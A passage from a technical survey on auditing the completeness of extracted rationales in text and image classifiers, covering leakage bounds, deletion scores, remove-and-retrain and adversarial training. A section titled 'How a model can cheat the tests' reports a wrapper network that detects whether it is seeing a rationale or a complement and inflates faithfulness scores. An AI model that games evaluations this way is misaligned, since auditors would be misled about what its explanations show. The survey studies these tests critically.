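The bound is loosest when a few texts leak everything and the rest leak nothing. In the reversed-cue example, an accuracy of 55% proves only 0.007 of the 0.1 bits of leakage. Cross-entropy gives a tighter bound there, since a well-calibrated adversary would measure the full 0.1 bits. Both methods give lower bounds on leakage, so an auditor can report the larger figure.

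For an unbalanced label, H(Y) replaces the 1 in the bound. If one comment in ten is an attack, an adversary that always answers "harmless" is 90% accurate, but H(Y) and h(0.1) are both 0.469, so the bound is correctly zero. Sampling error also affects the bound. With balanced labels and 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77.5% to 82.5%, and the lower end gives a bound of only 0.23 bits.

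### The floor, the random selection and the gaps

An accuracy of 75% on the complement is hard to interpret without baselines. On the short beer reviews in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a classifier given the full text was right 87.1% of the time, and an adversary given no words was right 51.3% of the time. When a random selection averaging about eight words was removed, the adversary was still right 83.1% of the time. The remaining text therefore carried at least 0.34 bits of information about the label, compared with at least 0.45 for the full text. A selector whose complements score 83% has removed no more evidence than a random selection would. One whose complements score 75% has removed more, but the adversary's accuracy is still far above the 51.3% it gets with no words.

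The random selection should match the rationale in shape as well as length. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blanked out half of each image in a set of bird photographs and trained new classifiers on the rest. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so scattered gaps remove little of it. The same is probably true of text to a lesser degree. Giving each text the mask of another text of similar length is an easy way to keep the number of words and separate spans the same.

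The fresh adversary can also read the gaps. If a selector marks every insult in every attack and nothing in harmless comments, the conversion reports a full bit of leakage even though the rationales are complete. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that a mask's shape alone can reveal the class and distort scores based on removing features. When the blanks are visible, the complement C determines the mask M, and leakage splits exactly into two parts:

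I(Y;C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M)

The first part of the leakage comes from the gaps and the second from the words. The adversary in step 5, which is given only the masks, estimates the first part. If it does as well as the adversary that is given the complements, there may be no missing evidence. Subtracting the leakage measured from the masks from the leakage measured from the complements gives an estimate of what the words reveal, but not a bound, because either measurement may be too low. An auditor who wants an adversary that relies on words can train it with swapped masks, as Carton and colleagues did, and then test it on the real complements.

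### Checks that use people

If an explanation has to cover what people would mark, the direct check is recall against human annotations, but this works only if the annotators marked everything. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets with marked rationales in *ERASER*. They warn that these rationales are usually enough to justify the label but not necessarily exhaustive. For three of the datasets, they paid for new annotations covering all the evidence in some or all of the test texts. On the other datasets that lack exhaustive markings, recall is a noisy measure of completeness, because a selector can find every marked passage and still miss evidence that nobody marked.

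Annotators also miss evidence. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators marked on average 73% of the words that the majority marked. On film reviews, the figure was 99%. A selector with a recall of 73% is therefore about as thorough as one annotator on BoolQ, but much less thorough than one on film reviews.

Recall counted in words can be high even when a selector misses important evidence. If a comment contains a 30-word tirade and a two-word slur, a selector that marks only the tirade has a recall of 94%. Counting passages as well as words avoids this problem. DeYoung and colleagues count a passage as found if the words marked by both the selector and the annotator make up more than half of the words marked by at least one of them.

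When no annotations are available, people can act as the adversary. The evaluators in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* saw only the unselected words of a beer review and guessed whether it was positive or negative. They then said whether the words had been enough to decide, answering "unknown" if they had guessed at random. The second question helps separate lucky guesses from those based on real evidence.

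This test finds leftover evidence that a reader would notice, which matters more to a moderator than faint statistical patterns. But it measures whether readers can infer the label from the complement, and a complement can contain evidence without revealing the label. For example, a reader who sees one mild complaint in an otherwise neutral text may answer "unknown". Readers may also overlook cues that a network would find, so a guess rate near 50% does not replace testing with a trained adversary.

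### Deleting the rationale from a fixed model

The most common automatic test needs no training. It removes the rationale and records how far an existing classifier's confidence falls. DeYoung and colleagues call the result comprehensiveness, but "deletion score" describes it better:

deletion score = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

Here m(x)ⱼ is the probability that the model assigns to its predicted class j given the whole text x, and x∖r is the text without the rationale r. If removing the rationale lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is 0.6. A negative score means that removing the rationale raised the probability.

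For methods that rank words instead of selecting a set, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the scores. They also score a random ranking, because the size of the fall depends on the model. On film reviews, the best method scored 0.187 out of a possible 1, about three times the random ranking's 0.058.

A selection can have a high deletion score and still be incomplete, for two reasons. The fixed model may ignore evidence that remains after the deletion, as the left-hand classifier does with the image made of two identical halves. It may also fail only because a text with many deletions is unlike its training data.

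Three-player models are harder to check because their predictor is trained only on rationales. Both the whole text and the complement differ from its training inputs, so the score has to come from another classifier. For models of this type, DeYoung and colleagues report only agreement with human annotations.

### Removing features and retraining

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar inputs matter. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), takes the pixels that an interpretability method ranks highest and replaces them with an average colour in both the training and test images. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. They ran the test five times at each of several levels of removal, and compared the methods with a random ranking and a simple edge detector.

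The random ranking gave the clearest result. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their network's accuracy was 76.68%. After they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%, recovering 63 of the 76 lost points. A deletion test on the original network would have suggested that almost all the information was gone, even though most of what the classifier needed was still there.

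They confirmed the problem on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. The fixed model's accuracy fell early, as if the removed features had been informative. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

Applying remove and retrain to a selector's rationales is the same as training a fresh adversary on the complements. It tests whether evidence remains in the complements, whereas the deletion score tests what one deployed model relies on. People usually object that the retrained network is not the network under examination, and that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a redundant feature has gone, which Hooker and colleagues discuss themselves. Both are real faults in a test of what a deployed model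 relies on. But an auditor checking for missing evidence wants both properties, because a new network that succeeds with any remaining copy shows that the explanation was incomplete.

Song and colleagues blurred maps that score each pixel's importance to a classifier. Blurring cannot add information about the classifier, yet one type improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74, across three image datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. Blurred maps remove solid patches, which take out more of the object. They also construct a case in which processing erases everything a map reveals about the model and the map's score improves. A good ROAR score therefore does not show that a map describes the model, but it still measures how much label information the removal destroyed, which is what matters for completeness.

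### Why the scores disagree

An auditor who runs several tests should expect them to conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reformulates eight published criteria for judging whether an explanation reflects a model's behaviour. It defines each criterion by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

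They also construct a small model for which a different explanation scores best on each of three criteria. The model has four features and gives the whole input a score of 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. *Infidelity* is the average squared gap between these drops and the importance values that an explanation assigns. The *sufficiency score* is the drop in the model's score when only the rationale remains.

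| Features in the rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency score (lower is better) | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Features 3 and 4 have the smallest effects when removed individually, but removing both causes a 19-point drop because either can substitute for the other. The same happens with repeated insults. A method that scores words by their individual effects will rank the insults last, and only a test that removes them together will show their importance.

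Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts reflect two different claims rather than measurement error: "the prediction depends on these features" and "these features are enough for the prediction." A highlighted passage does not show which claim is meant, so the choice has to be based on how the explanation will be used. They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. In their example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A procedure that splits the joint effect evenly gives 2 each to short history and high use, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the short history or the high use would have helped the applicant more, because it would have removed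 the full 4 points.

Their example proves that rankings can reverse, but it doesn't show how often they do in practice. Their framework covers only tests on a fixed model, so it excludes remove-and-retrain tests.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested the sufficiency score on six datasets with human rationales, covering tasks from hate speech to grammar. They used four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters and trained each one three times per task. If a low score means that a rationale is informative, such rationales should be easy for models to identify, and training models to attend to them should help.

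Neither expectation held up. The score was unrelated to how well a model could learn to pick out the rationale words. On individual texts, low scores did not go with correct predictions, and for some models high scores did. In the task where BERT gained most from guided attention, its accuracy was 62 percentage points higher on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest. For ModernBERT the gap was one point. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the influence of the surrounding words, not the strength of the rationale, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

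Part of the pattern may come from the formula, which is illustrated with the probability of the correct label. If a model gets a two-way decision wrong, that probability is below 0.5 before anything is removed, so the score cannot exceed 0.5 and the text is unlikely to have one of the highest scores. Whether or not the formula contributes to the pattern, the score doesn't help find missing evidence. A rationale that marks only one of five insults can get a sufficiency score of zero, the best value for a rationale that is supposed to be enough on its own.

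### How a model can cheat the tests

A developer can also raise these scores on purpose. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) wrapped a classifier in a second network that detects whether an input is a whole text, a rationale or a complement. Whole texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions and explanations stay the same. The wrapper sets the probability of the predicted class to 0 for a complement and 1 for a rationale.

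On film reviews, with the most heavily weighted 10% of words as the rationale, the wrapper raised the deletion score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the classifier's performance. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for the best method without it. The wrapper can inflate the score because the score is computed from the outputs of the model being tested, and because texts with missing words are easy to recognise.

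EVAL-X, which tests for label encoding using a classifier trained on random masks, has a similar weakness. Hsia and colleagues took only the predicted label from the classifier being explained, then selected the words in the text most typical of that label. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full texts. This fall was below their threshold of ten percentage points, so it did not count as a sign of encoding. When they had access to EVAL-X itself, one well-chosen word was enough to match the classifier exactly.

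It is debatable whether the ten words are a code. By Puli and colleagues' definition, a selection encodes the label only if the choice of words reveals more about the label than the words themselves do, and "excellent" is evidence of a good review regardless of how it was selected. The single word chosen by querying EVAL-X is harder to defend, because it can be any word that happens to affect that network's output.

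Hsia and colleagues doubt that retraining solves the problem, objecting that it produces a different model from the one to be explained and that nobody has given a positive argument for its usefulness. But retraining is useful for checking completeness, because a retrained adversary's accuracy puts a lower bound on leakage. The wrapper also cannot interfere with this check, because the auditor trains the adversary and takes only the masks from the developer's model.

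If developers repeat the audit after every change and keep whichever selector scores best, they gradually fit the selector to the architectures in the audit, so even fresh adversaries can no longer provide an independent test. Developers should keep at least one architecture and one set of test texts out of development until the final check.

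## What the experiments found

Few published experiments are as thorough as this audit. Most count how many of the human-marked words the selector found, and only some also report how well a network predicts the label from the words the selector left out. The text experiments from 2018 to 2021 used recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced, so the results are better evidence of the effect of adding an adversary than of how well a current system would perform.

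### Personal attacks on Wikipedia

Carton and colleagues trained their models on roughly 100,000 Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled. To test the rationales, they had 40 students mark the attacks in 1,089 comments, with about four students reading each one. They kept the words that a majority had marked, tuned the models on 549 of these comments and compared the models on the other 540.

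| Source of the rationale | Word precision | Word recall | Passage precision | Passage recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player model | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Two-player model, default output set to 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| The same with an adversary | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Average student | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

With the default output fixed at 0.05, adding the adversary raised word recall from 0.49 to 0.58 and left precision at 0.48. The selector therefore marked about 18% more words, and roughly half of the extra words were right. Accuracy stayed at 95%.

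Passage recall, which counts an attack as found if the selector marked any word of it, rose only from 0.86 to 0.87. The adversary therefore mostly led the selector to mark more of the attacks it had already partly marked, and to find few that it had missed. Students usually marked whole phrases, so some of the extra words may be pronouns and articles next to an insult already highlighted. The benefit to a moderator is therefore smaller than the rise in word recall suggests. More than half of the passages the selector marked contained nothing that the majority of students had marked.

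The two models were tuned separately, which resulted in a length penalty of 0.0015 per word with the adversary and 0.0006 without it. A higher penalty discourages marking words, so it cannot explain the higher recall, but it probably explains why precision held steady while recall rose. Because the penalties differ, the comparison doesn't show what the adversary would do at a fixed penalty. The reported significance test compares each modified model with the original two-player model, so it doesn't test the adversary's contribution separately.

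The two-player model's recall was already surprisingly high for a model expected to stop at the first clear insult. To find out why, the researchers took rationales made of several passages, removed one passage at a time and recalculated the loss. In 65% of cases the loss fell, so the passage had not been worth marking. But on average, removing a passage raised the loss, because the increases in the other 35% of cases were large.

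A selector that cannot distinguish these cases does best by routinely marking extra passages. Suppose leaving out a second insult raises the squared error by 0.02 in a third of comments and makes no difference in the rest. The average increase is about 0.0067, which is more than the 0.0036 penalty for marking a separate two-word insult at the two-player weights. Marking it every time is therefore better, even though it is unnecessary in two comments out of three.

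With the adversary, the share of unnecessary passages fell from 65% to 47%. The two figures are hard to compare because the higher length penalty makes each removal reduce the loss more. If the recalculated loss included the adversarial penalty, that penalty would have had the opposite effect, because returning an insult to the complement increases it. Carton and colleagues call the gain in recall modest and expect a larger one where the two-player model stays closer to a minimal rationale.

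### Recall on beer reviews

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* tested the three-player game on 80,000 beer reviews, each labelled positive or negative for appearance. Another 994 reviews had annotations showing which aspect of the beer each sentence described. The researchers tuned every model on accuracy alone, without looking at these annotations, so their models lacked one advantage that Carton and colleagues gave theirs.

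The experiments tested the adversary with an ordinary selector and with a label-aware one, which receives a predicted label along with the text. The table gives the results when each selector marked 20% of the words. A classifier given the full text was right 87.59% of the time.

| Selector | Accuracy from the rationale | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no adversary | 83.88% | 79.98% |
| Ordinary, with adversary | 84.25% | 85.16% |
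| Label-aware, no adversary | 87.50% | 59.63% |
| Label-aware, with adversary | 86.86% | 79.40% |

The adversary raised the ordinary selector's recall by 5.2 percentage points and the label-aware selector's by 19.8. The larger gain only made up for most of the recall lost by giving the selector a label, since it brought recall to 79.40%, slightly below that of the ordinary selector without an adversary. Combining the label and the adversary helped accuracy, which came close to that obtained with the full text.

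Reviewers often describe appearance in a single sentence, so a selector can score well here by finding that sentence. High recall on this task does not show that a selector would find evidence scattered through a text.

### Leakage in short reviews

A harder test used only the passages about appearance, so the selector had to choose among words that were all on the right subject. The training set had 12,000 passages, and rationales averaged eight words, split into four pieces. Nobody had marked the evidence in these passages, so the researchers measured how well a network could predict the label from the complement.

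Because the labels are balanced, the error rates convert directly into lower bounds on leakage.

| Words removed | Accuracy from what remains | Leakage is at least (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 0.45 |
| A random selection | 83.1% | 0.34 |
| Ordinary selector, no adversary | 74.6% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary selector, with adversary | 73.2% | 0.16 |
| Label-aware selector, no adversary | 85.8% | 0.41 |
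| Label-aware selector, with adversary | 73.6% | 0.17 |
| All | 51.3% | 0.00 |

For the ordinary selector, the adversary lowered accuracy on the complement by only 1.4 percentage points. With fewer than 2,000 test passages, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so this difference could easily be due to chance. A new network might also have scored above 73.2% on the three-player complements, since that score seems to come from the adversary used in training.

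Most of the reduction in leakage came from choosing a rationale, with the two-player selector lowering the bound from 0.45 bits to 0.18. Adding the adversary lowered it by another 0.02 bits. The eight-word limit may account for part of the remaining leakage, because it may be too short to hold all the evidence in a passage.

The adversary had a much clearer effect on the label-aware selector. Without it, removing the selector's rationale hurt prediction less than removing random words, even though the selector's own predictor was right 87.0% of the time from that rationale. This is a clear case of label encoding. The adversary reduced leakage to about the level of the other selectors, but no lower.

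Even when people choose the rationale, the remaining text can still predict the label. *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability of Clinical Text Classification Models?* (2025) used cancer pathology reports in which human-marked rationales covered about 4% of the text. Classifiers trained to identify the primary cancer site from the other 96% far outperformed those trained on the marked passages. A short rationale that is a sensible justification can easily omit most of the usable information.

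### Relations, technical questions and human readers

The same researchers tried the method on sentences that each name two entities, such as a virus and an infection. The model chose one of 19 classes for the relation between them, such as cause and effect. Rationales averaged six words in three pieces. With the ordinary selector, the adversary reduced accuracy on the complement from 36.8% to 30.9%, and accuracy on the rationale rose from 73.5% to 75.0%. With the label-aware selector, accuracy on the complement fell from 56.6% to 29.1%.

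The fall of 5.9 points for the ordinary selector is too large to be sampling error, but a lot of information remained. With no words at all, the network was right 4.9% of the time. These accuracies cannot be simply converted into bits, because the formula for a balanced binary label does not apply to 19 classes of unequal size.

One example sentence reports that a few strains of avian influenza virus have caused infections in people. The ordinary two-player selector stopped at "have caused" and left out the infections, while the label-aware three-player selector marked both the virus and the infections. In another sentence, about working for a software company to pay off college loans, the three-player selector added "loans" and "working", although the two named entities, "software" and "company", were enough to establish the relation. The researchers suspect that these extra words just happen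 to appear with the label in this dataset.

On AskUbuntu, a collection of questions about Ubuntu, the researchers measured mean average precision, which is high when related questions appear near the top of the ranking. It was 51.55 with the full text and 38.97 with none. With the two-player selector, the complement (the words left out) scored 47.84, more than the 43.64 for the rationale (the words marked). Adding an adversary raised the rationale's score to 48.58 and lowered the complement's to 46.13, but the complement still kept 57% of the improvement that the full text gives over no text, compared with 71% before. With the label-aware three-player model, the complement scored 48.37, almost as high as the rationale's 48.55.

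The researchers blame the many informative words in the questions and the early end of training. If the first explanation is right, adversarial training may do worst on texts with many separate pieces of evidence, where completeness matters most.

Human readers also found less evidence of sentiment in the complements (the words left out of the rationales) of a three-player model. The two evaluators saw only the complements of short beer reviews. They guessed the sentiment correctly 63.5% of the time with the ordinary two-player selector and 58.0% with the label-aware three-player selector. They answered "unknown" for 43.5% and 54.0% of the reviews, respectively, and this second difference was statistically significant. But the three-player model changed the selector's input as well as adding an adversary, so the comparison does not isolate the adversary's effect.

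When evaluators thought the three-player model had left them enough evidence, they were right 66.3% of the time. Their overall accuracy of 58.0% implies that they were right 51% of the time on the rest, no better than guessing, which supports their judgement that they lacked usable evidence in those cases. A trained network reached 73.6% on complements from the same kind of model, so much of the remaining evidence was usable by a network but not by these readers. The leftover evidence is therefore less serious for a moderator or a customer than the network's accuracy suggests.

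### Finding objects in photographs

The image experiments used object location as a substitute for annotated evidence. The researchers drew a box around the largest connected part of the mask and counted an error if the box overlapped too little with the object's true box. This measures how well the mask matches where people say an object is, but it is a poor test of completeness when a photograph contains several objects, because finding one of them is enough to avoid an error.

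Żołna and colleagues reduced the error on ImageNet from 53.5% with a fixed classifier to 36.1% with retrained ones. A method trained with object positions had an error of 34.3%, and the best earlier method trained without them, by Dabkowski and Gal, had an error of 36.7%. Dabkowski and Gal also used a fixed classifier, but their objective was more complex and designed to prevent masks that merely confuse the network. The 17-point improvement is therefore partly due to the weakness of the fixed-classifier baseline.

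Retraining also helped more when the selector shared most of its weights with the classifier, as in the main experiment, where it reduced the error by 17.4 points. When the two were separate, it reduced the error by 8.7 points, from 55.5% with a fixed classifier to 46.8% with a retrained pool. Sharing weights may help because the selector can use whatever the classifier learns as it adapts to masked images.

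Żołna and colleagues also tested the selector on object classes that neither it nor the classifier had seen in training. They trained on 500 of the 1,000 classes and tested on the rest in four groups. Errors on the unseen classes were 3 to 5 points higher than for a system trained on every class. Errors on the classes it had seen were also 2 to 3 points higher, because the training set was smaller. The selector had evidently learned to recognise objects in general, without depending much on knowing each class.

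Phang and colleagues examined the benefit of retraining more closely by varying two objectives. Under one, the classifier must recognise the object from the selected pixels, as a predictor does with a rationale. The other is Żołna and colleagues' entropy penalty on the unselected pixels. The table gives the location error on 50,000 images held out from the training set.

| What the objective covers | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifiers |
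|---|---|---|
| Selected pixels only | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| Unselected pixels only | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Both | 35.7% | 33.4% |

Retraining the classifier made no useful difference when the objective covered only the selected pixels. It reduced the error by 5.4 points when the objective covered only the unselected pixels, where a fixed classifier is easiest to fool. Adding the objective on the selected pixels reduced the error by 4.0 points without retraining, probably because scattered holes can confuse a fixed classifier without removing the object, but the pixels taken from those holes do not show the object clearly enough to satisfy the added objective.

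The fixed classifier did less well on the official validation images, which Phang and colleagues had kept for the final test. Their best system with a fixed classifier had an error of 39.7%, compared with 35.8% for their best with retraining. Combining the objectives therefore gives much of the benefit without retraining the classifier, though retraining reduces the error further.

Results on other measures were less consistent. Phang and colleagues also compared masks with the exact outlines of objects in a second collection, OpenImages, using a score where higher is better. With both objectives, retraining raised the score from 57.3 to 60.2. But the highest score, 64.2, came from a fixed classifier and an objective that made the classifier less likely to give the right answer from the unselected pixels.

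Marking the entire image gave an error of only 50.9% on their held-out images, because many objects fill most of the photograph. The fixed-classifier baseline of Żołna and colleagues, at 53.5% on the official images, was therefore roughly as bad as a mask that selects everything. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) gives another reason for caution, arguing that reported progress on this task between 2016 and 2019 was illusory because researchers had tuned their methods with different amounts of information about object positions and had not chosen the best threshold for each method. Once these conditions were equalised, an older method still performed best. Phang and colleagues chose their settings by location error for both fixed and retrained classifiers, so the gap between the two classifiers' errors is more trustworthy than either error alone.

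### Later comparisons on reviews

Two later studies used the three-player game as a baseline for their own methods and found smaller and less reliable gains. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020), from the group that proposed the game, ran the game's published code on beer reviews chosen because the ratings for different aspects were closely correlated. Each selector had to mark one unbroken stretch of 10, 20 or 30 words. The table gives recall without and with the adversary.

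| Length in words | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% → 6.8% | 15.3% → 24.4% | 17.2% → 8.5% |
| 20 | 11.3% → 13.5% | 34.2% → 35.9% | 23.8% → 24.9% |
| 30 | 33.1% → 15.9% | 60.1% → 49.7% | 33.8% → 39.3% |

Recall rose in six of the nine comparisons but fell enough in the other three to make the average change slightly negative. When ratings for different aspects are correlated, comments on one aspect help predict the rating for another, which makes the adversary less useful for finding what people would mark. A selector limited to one stretch of text also cannot collect evidence from several places, however strong the penalty.

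The two-player model also used the straight-through method to estimate the gradient through the mask, while the three-player code used the noisier policy gradient. Some of the falls may therefore come from unstable training rather than the adversary. *Distribution Matching for Rationalization* (2021) reprints the three-player results for ten words, so its table is not another replication.

In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) ran a similar comparison on Amazon electronics reviews, with 20,000 for training and 471 annotated ones for testing. They treated the 50 words after "pros:" or "cons:" as the evidence and required each selector to mark one stretch of 30 words.

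| Selector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no adversary | 75.5% | 32.6% | 18.8% |
| Ordinary, with adversary | 70.0% | 49.4% | 28.4% |
| Label-aware, with adversary | 75.2% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

The adversary raised the ordinary selector's recall from 18.8% to 28.4%, but accuracy fell by 5.5 points. With a label-aware selector, accuracy recovered but recall fell below that of the plain two-player model. At the fixed rationale length, even a perfect selection could reach a recall of only about 58%, because the marked evidence was longer than the rationale.

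On beer reviews, Antognini and Faltings found no benefit in recall averaged over five aspects. Average recall went from 22.1% to 22.5% with 20-word rationales and fell from 16.6% to 13.5% with 10-word rationales. At 20 words, some individual aspects changed much more, with recall rising from 16.7% to 28.4% for taste and falling from 24.1% to 12.0% for palate. Antognini and Faltings attribute the poor results of the three-player models to the instability of the policy gradient, which their two-player model did not use. Their comparison therefore has the same weakness as the one in *Invariant Rationalization*.

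### One transformer in all three roles

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, by Marc Brinner and Sina Zarrieß, avoids this noise by removing the sampling. It also replaces the three networks with one, which the researchers call the rationalized transformer predictor. For each text, training works as follows:

1. The transformer reads the whole text and produces a probability for each label, together with a separate mask for each label.
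2. The mask for a correct label creates two altered texts. One fades the unselected words towards a blank, and the other fades the selected words.
3. The same transformer reads both altered texts. It should still predict the label from the selected words, but give that label a low probability when it reads the complement.
4. The resulting gradient changes how the transformer produces masks. It does not train the transformer to classify the altered texts better.

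The classifier learns only from whole texts, so it has no chance to become better at using what the mask leaves behind. With the weights that Brinner and Zarrieß chose, the loss for a text with one correct label c is

2 × classification loss on the whole text + 5 × classification loss on the rationale + 5 × max{p(c | complement) − α, 0} + 3 × size penalty + 3 × smoothness penalty

Here p(c | complement) is the probability that the transformer gives the correct label when it reads the complement. The penalty stops once this probability falls below a small constant α, so the selector need not drive it to zero. If a text has several correct labels, the rationale and complement terms are summed over them.

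The mask's design favours whole phrases. For every word i, the transformer produces a weight wᵢ, which says how relevant the word is, and a width σᵢ, which says how far that relevance spreads. The mask value of word j is

mⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−d(i,j)² / σᵢ))

where d(i,j) is the distance between the two words. A word with a weight of 4 and a width of 3 adds 4 to its own score, 2.9 to that of each neighbour, 1.1 two words away and 0.2 three words away. The smoothness penalty, which replaces the usual penalty on transitions, pulls every width towards 3.

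The final prediction comes from the whole text, so the selector cannot determine it by encoding the label in the mask, and the predictor cannot get stuck on the first kind of evidence the selector marks. But the penalty on the complement is a narrower test than in the original game, because it only checks whether this transformer, as it stands, would still recognise the label from the unmarked text. The mask can therefore leave out evidence that the transformer ignores. This is acceptable for auditing the transformer, but not for a moderator who needs to see all the relevant evidence.

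Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on 2,000 film reviews and on 954 titles and abstracts about invasive species, labelled with the scientific hypotheses they address. They rebuilt the two-player and three-player models with the same transformers they used in their own method. The table shows two measures. For the first, each method marks as many words as the annotators did in that text, which makes precision and recall equal. The second is a deletion score, the average fall in the correct label's probability as the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of words are removed.

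| Method | Films: recall | Films: deletion score | Abstracts: recall | Abstracts: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 31.2% | 0.238 | 22.2% | 0.191 |
| Two-player | 50.8% | 0.210 | 27.0% | 0.367 |
| Three-player | 46.5% | 0.354 | 28.6% | 0.472 |
| Rationalized transformer | 54.4% | 0.851 | 41.6% | 0.697 |
| Model trained on human markings | 62.6% | 0.638 | 50.9% | 0.396 |

Adding an adversary to the two-player model raised the deletion score on both datasets. Recall rose by 1.6 points on the abstracts but fell by 4.3 on the film reviews, so even with modern transformers, the original game did not reliably match human annotations. The three-player model classified film reviews better than the two-player one, with an F1 score of 0.955 against 0.930, but classified abstracts worse, with 0.703 against 0.753.

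The rationalized transformer did better on every measure in the table, and its classification F1 scores of 0.975 and 0.777 were level with those of an ordinary classifier. But when allowed to select as many words as the annotators had marked, it still missed 46% of the marked words in the film reviews and 58% in the abstracts.

The rationalized transformer's high deletion scores show that it found words its own predictions depended on. The scores are less useful for comparing it with the older designs, because the predictors in those designs learn only from rationales. The comparison is also weaker because the rationalized transformer trains its masks for nearly the same goal that the deletion score measures, using the same classifier. Brinner and Zarrieß did not train a fresh network on the text outside the rationales, so the results do not show how much another model could still learn from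 it.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty on the complement, because the mask design and the training method changed with it. MaRC, an earlier method by the same researchers, uses the same mask design but fits a new mask to each text. When they trained a network to imitate MaRC's masks, its recall was 53.4% on films and 40.2% on abstracts, close to the full method's. Much of the improvement in recall may therefore come from the mask design and from learning across many texts. The full method's advantage was larger on the deletion score, where the imitating network scored 0.652 on films and 0.503 on abstracts.

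The training used no human annotations directly, but the researchers used some to choose which version of each model to keep. For the abstracts, they kept the version that best combined classification performance with agreement with annotators on validation texts. A team without annotations would have to choose in another way, and might not reach the same recall. Training also takes longer than for an ordinary classifier, because the transformer has to read the altered texts and the masks improve more slowly than the predictions. Once trained, the model produces a label and a rationale in one pass, whereas methods such as MaRC need hundreds.

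### Gains and remaining evidence

The table shows the effect of adding an adversary or, in the image studies, of retraining it. For studies that did not measure leakage, the last column gives the share of human-marked words that the selector missed.

| Study and task | Without → with | Evidence left out |
|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues, personal attacks | Recall 49% → 58% | 42% of marked words |
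| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, full beer reviews | Recall 80.0% → 85.2% | 14.8% of marked words |
| Same study, short beer reviews | Accuracy from complement 74.6% → 73.2% | At least 0.16 bits |
| Same study, short beer reviews, label-aware selector | Accuracy from complement 85.8% → 73.6% | At least 0.17 bits |
| Same study, relations | Accuracy from complement 36.8% → 30.9% | 26 points above the score with no words |
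| Same study, AskUbuntu | Complement's ranking score 47.8 → 46.1 | 7.2 points above the score with no words |
| Żołna and colleagues, ImageNet | Location error 53.5% → 36.1% | Not measured in bits |
| Phang and colleagues, ImageNet, both objectives | Location error 35.7% → 33.4% | Not measured in bits |
| *Invariant Rationalization*, beer reviews, 30 words | Average recall 42.3% → 34.9% | 65% of marked words |
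| Antognini and Faltings, Amazon reviews | Recall 18.8% → 28.4% | 72% of marked words |
| Brinner and Zarrieß, film reviews, three-player model | Recall 50.8% → 46.5% | 54% of marked words |
| Same study, abstracts, three-player model | Recall 27.0% → 28.6% | 71% of marked words |

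## Why an adversary's failure does not prove completeness

In most of these experiments the adversary still did better than chance on the complement, which proves that the rationale left evidence out. Failure is harder to interpret, because even a freshly trained adversary may do no better than chance on a selector's complements while the rationales still omit evidence that a moderator or clinician needs. The rationales may also contain words that are not evidence.

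### When the adversary is too weak

Measured leakage is only a lower bound on true leakage, so true leakage could be any amount even when the adversary extracts nothing. For the same reason, a drop in measured leakage during training, say from 0.4 bits to 0.1, could mean that the selector moved evidence into the rationale or that the adversary became worse at using evidence still in the complement.

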